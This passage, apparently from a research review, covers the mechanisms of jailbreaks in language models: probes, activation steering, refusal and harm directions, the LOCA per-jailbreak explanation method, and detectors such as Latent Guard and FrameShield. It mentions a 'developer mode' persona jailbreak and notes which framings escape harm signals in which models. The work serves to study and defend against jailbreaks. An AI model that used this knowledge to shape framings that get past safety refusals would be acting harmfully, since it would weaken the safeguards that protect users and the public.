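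Some tests must also have been small. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best method succeeded 14% of the time, or about 42 times in 300 attempts.

The probes did pick up something that affects the model's answer. The researchers tested this on 100 plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. When they changed the model's activations so that a probe would predict success, the attack success rate nearly doubled, and changes in the other direction reduced it. Small neural networks guided these changes better than linear probes did, which suggests that a single direction misses some of the relevant information. At least part of what the probes learned must be general, because changing features specific to particular jailbreak methods shouldn't have had much effect on plain requests.

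### How both results can hold

Ball and colleagues asked whether pushing the activations back along one vector restores refusal, while Kirch and colleagues asked whether a classifier trained on some jailbreak methods can predict the success of another. Pushing along one vector can restore refusal even if the classifier can't predict the success of a method it wasn't trained on.

Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is the refusal signal, and the other two are marks left by attack A and attack B. The model refuses when the first number is above 3.

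| Prompt | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | (5, 0, 0) | Refuses |
| With attack A | (2, 4, 0) | Complies |
| With attack B | (2, 0, 4) | Complies |

The jailbreak vector for attack A is (−3, 4, 0). Subtracting it from attack B's activation gives (5, −4, 4), so the refusal signal, the first number, is back at 5 and the model refuses. But a probe trained on attack A might rely on the second number, which is always 0 in attack B, and would then predict that attack B fails. In this example, both attacks lower the refusal signal, but each also changes a different one of the other two numbers. The subtraction study would detect the shared effect, and the probe study would detect the difference.

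Real jailbreaks seem to fit this picture fairly well. The vectors in the first study were similar but far from identical, and their similarity fell only slightly when the researchers removed the harm direction. The two studies also shared only one model, Llama 3.2 3B, and only the second trained a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Running both tests on the same models and prompts would show how much of the disagreement remains.

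### What refusal depends on in different models

The routes may also differ between models, because refusal doesn't depend on the same information in all of them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested whether refusal in OLMo-3-7B depends on the model's broad sense of right and wrong or on a narrower signal of harm. The experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests that led the model to opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between the two requests in a pair, first in full and then only along k directions that represent moral content:

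transfer(k) = effect of swapping k directions / effect of the full swap

A transfer of 0.25 means that the partial swap had a quarter of the full effect.

| Moral directions swapped | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral content kept changing the model's judgement, but its effect on refusal levelled off. Swapping a single harm direction had a similar effect on refusal (0.33). Reblitz-Richardson infers that refusal in OLMo depends on a harm signal and not on most of what the model represents about morality. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral directions.

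Some of the evidence is weak. The estimated gap between judgement and refusal was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the true gap could be zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one behavioural test, which makes it an unusual choice for studying refusal.

Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. Swapping moral content had about the same effect on refusal (0.85) as on judgement (0.79), while the harm direction alone reached 0.59. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but the sample was too small to say where. If these results are right, a framing that hides the most obvious signs of harm might get past OLMo but not Llama. Nobody has tested this, because the experiments did not include framing jailbreaks.

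In gpt-oss-20b, the decision to refuse can still change after the model has processed the prompt. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an analysis judging the request harmful, the model refused all 7 harmless requests. When the analysis instead excused the request, the model answered 6 of 10 requests that it had always refused. These samples are tiny, but the result is consistent with the success of attacks that use imitated reasoning on the same model.

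### Refusals that change their wording

The third route requires a model to form a refusal without expressing it. Experiments on the wording of refusals show why this is hard to establish from the answers alone. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* gave Gemma-2-9B ten prompts about the model itself, such as a request for its system prompt, and added a harm direction at layer 20. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but the frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the frequency of these words was between 1.13 and 2.16.

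When the researchers instead removed 250 features linked to prompts about the model, the share of answers with refusal phrases fell from 100% to 35%. Ratings by a language-model judge showed little change in what the model disclosed, because many formal refusals had become deflections. Counting only refusal phrases would have suggested that the model no longer expressed the refusal, although it was still withholding the information.

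None of these prompts was a jailbreak. The experiments show that internal changes can alter the style of a refusal without changing the decision, but they do not show that a persona or a poem does this. The main evidence for the third route is still Zhong and Li's steering of a compliant persona, which did not establish whether the refusal signal stayed at full strength.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

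An average over many prompts can hide the fact that two successful jailbreaks worked differently. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore look for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse one particular jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, starts from a request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers:

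1. Match each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request, repeating or skipping some because the lengths differ.
2. For every token and every SAE feature, estimate how far restoring the plain request's value would bring the model's predicted first word closer to its refusal.
3. Restore the value with the largest estimated effect, run the model again, and repeat with new estimates.

The estimate for a feature direction v is

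change in gap ≈ (g·v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbreak)·v)

where the gap is the KL divergence between the two predictions for the first word, and g is its gradient. If g·v is −0.2 and the two activations differ by 3 along v, restoring the value should reduce the gap by about 0.6.

LOCA produced a refusal after an average of about six changes on Llama-3.1-8B and about nine in the later layers of Gemma-3-27B. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed even after 20. Most of the selected changes in Llama's early layers were at tokens of the user's message, while those in the middle layers were mostly at template tokens and punctuation. This fits the finding that harm and refusal are clearest at different positions.

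An answer here usually counts as a "refusal" if just its first word matches the first word of the original refusal. An answer can open like a refusal and then comply, as some roleplay answers did in Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge this problem and used a separate judge to check some full answers.

In one of their examples, which is close to a persona jailbreak, Llama answered a request about illegal firearms after the prompt said the model was operating in a special developer mode. Two changes at layer 11 were enough to produce a refusal: strengthening a feature for harmful requests at a template token, and weakening a feature for harmless coding requests at a punctuation mark in the user's message. The jailbreak seems to have weakened a sign of harm and made the request look like ordinary programming help.

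At layer 3, the same jailbreak needed five changes and was harder to interpret. The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misread that feature. Every change restores a value from the refused request, so each one undoes something the jailbreak did. But even when a few changes are enough, a different set might work just as well.

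### Detecting harm behind the framing

If a framing works by the second or third route, the model's own harm signal should still show that the request is harmful. Latent Guard, a detector from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, flags any prompt whose harm score is above zero. The table shows its accuracy on prompts that each model had handled wrongly, with the accuracy of Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, in brackets.

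| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG strings that worked | 100% (100%) | 91.0% (99.2%) | 100% (97.8%) |
| Templates that worked | 100% (76.0%) | 100% (50.0%) | 53.5% (91.4%) |
| Persuasion that worked | 41.6% (0%) | 65.0% (6.8%) | 75.0% (17.8%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 100% (84.4%) | 78.5% (50.0%) | 91.6% (50.0%) |

For the three attacks, Latent Guard's accuracy is also the share of successful jailbreaks that the model still represented as harmful. Llama 2 no longer represented nearly 60% of the persuasive rewordings as harmful, but it still represented all of the templates that way. Qwen2 no longer represented almost half of the templates as harmful. So the same kind of attack can work through different internal routes in different models, and sometimes within one model. The threshold of zero is a convenient choice, and a different one would change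 these shares.

The researchers also tested a fine-tuning attack, training a model on up to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The model then answered new harmful requests, but their harm scores barely changed.

Farzam and colleagues built a detector that looks at the framing instead. They made a set of prompts in which some pairs share a goal but differ in framing, and others share a framing but differ in goal. With these pairs, they trained a small network to split a chat model's activation into a goal vector and a framing vector. The network minimises

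loss = contrast + λ₁ × overlap + λ₂ × reconstruction error

The contrast term brings goal vectors together when two prompts share a goal, and framing vectors together when they share a framing. The overlap is the average squared dot product of the goal and framing vectors. For example, it is 0 for (1, 2) and (2, −1), but 16 for (1, 2) and (2, 1). The researchers do not try to reduce the overlap to zero, because some goals and framings don't make sense together. The last term ensures that the two vectors together keep enough information to rebuild the activation.

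Farzam and colleagues' detector, FrameShield, flags prompts with an unusual framing vector. They report that it improved detection across several model families with very little extra computation. They also found that information about goals and framings is concentrated at different layers. They study fluent prompts that keep a harmful goal but change its presentation, so their work applies more directly to personas and stories than studies of GCG strings do. A detector that relies on framing might also flag harmless fiction, so its error rate on creative writing matters a great deal.

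Another way to isolate the framing is to compare the same request tokens with and without the surrounding text:

difference = h(token, with the framing) − h(token, request alone)

The word is the same in both cases, so any difference must come from the text around it. This comparison suits a persona description placed before an unchanged request. It can't detect the effect of text added after the request, because each token in these models receives information only from earlier ones. It also can't be applied exactly to a request in verse or in the past tense, where the framing changes the words of the request. A defence could look for features that many jailbreaks change in the same way and steer them back.
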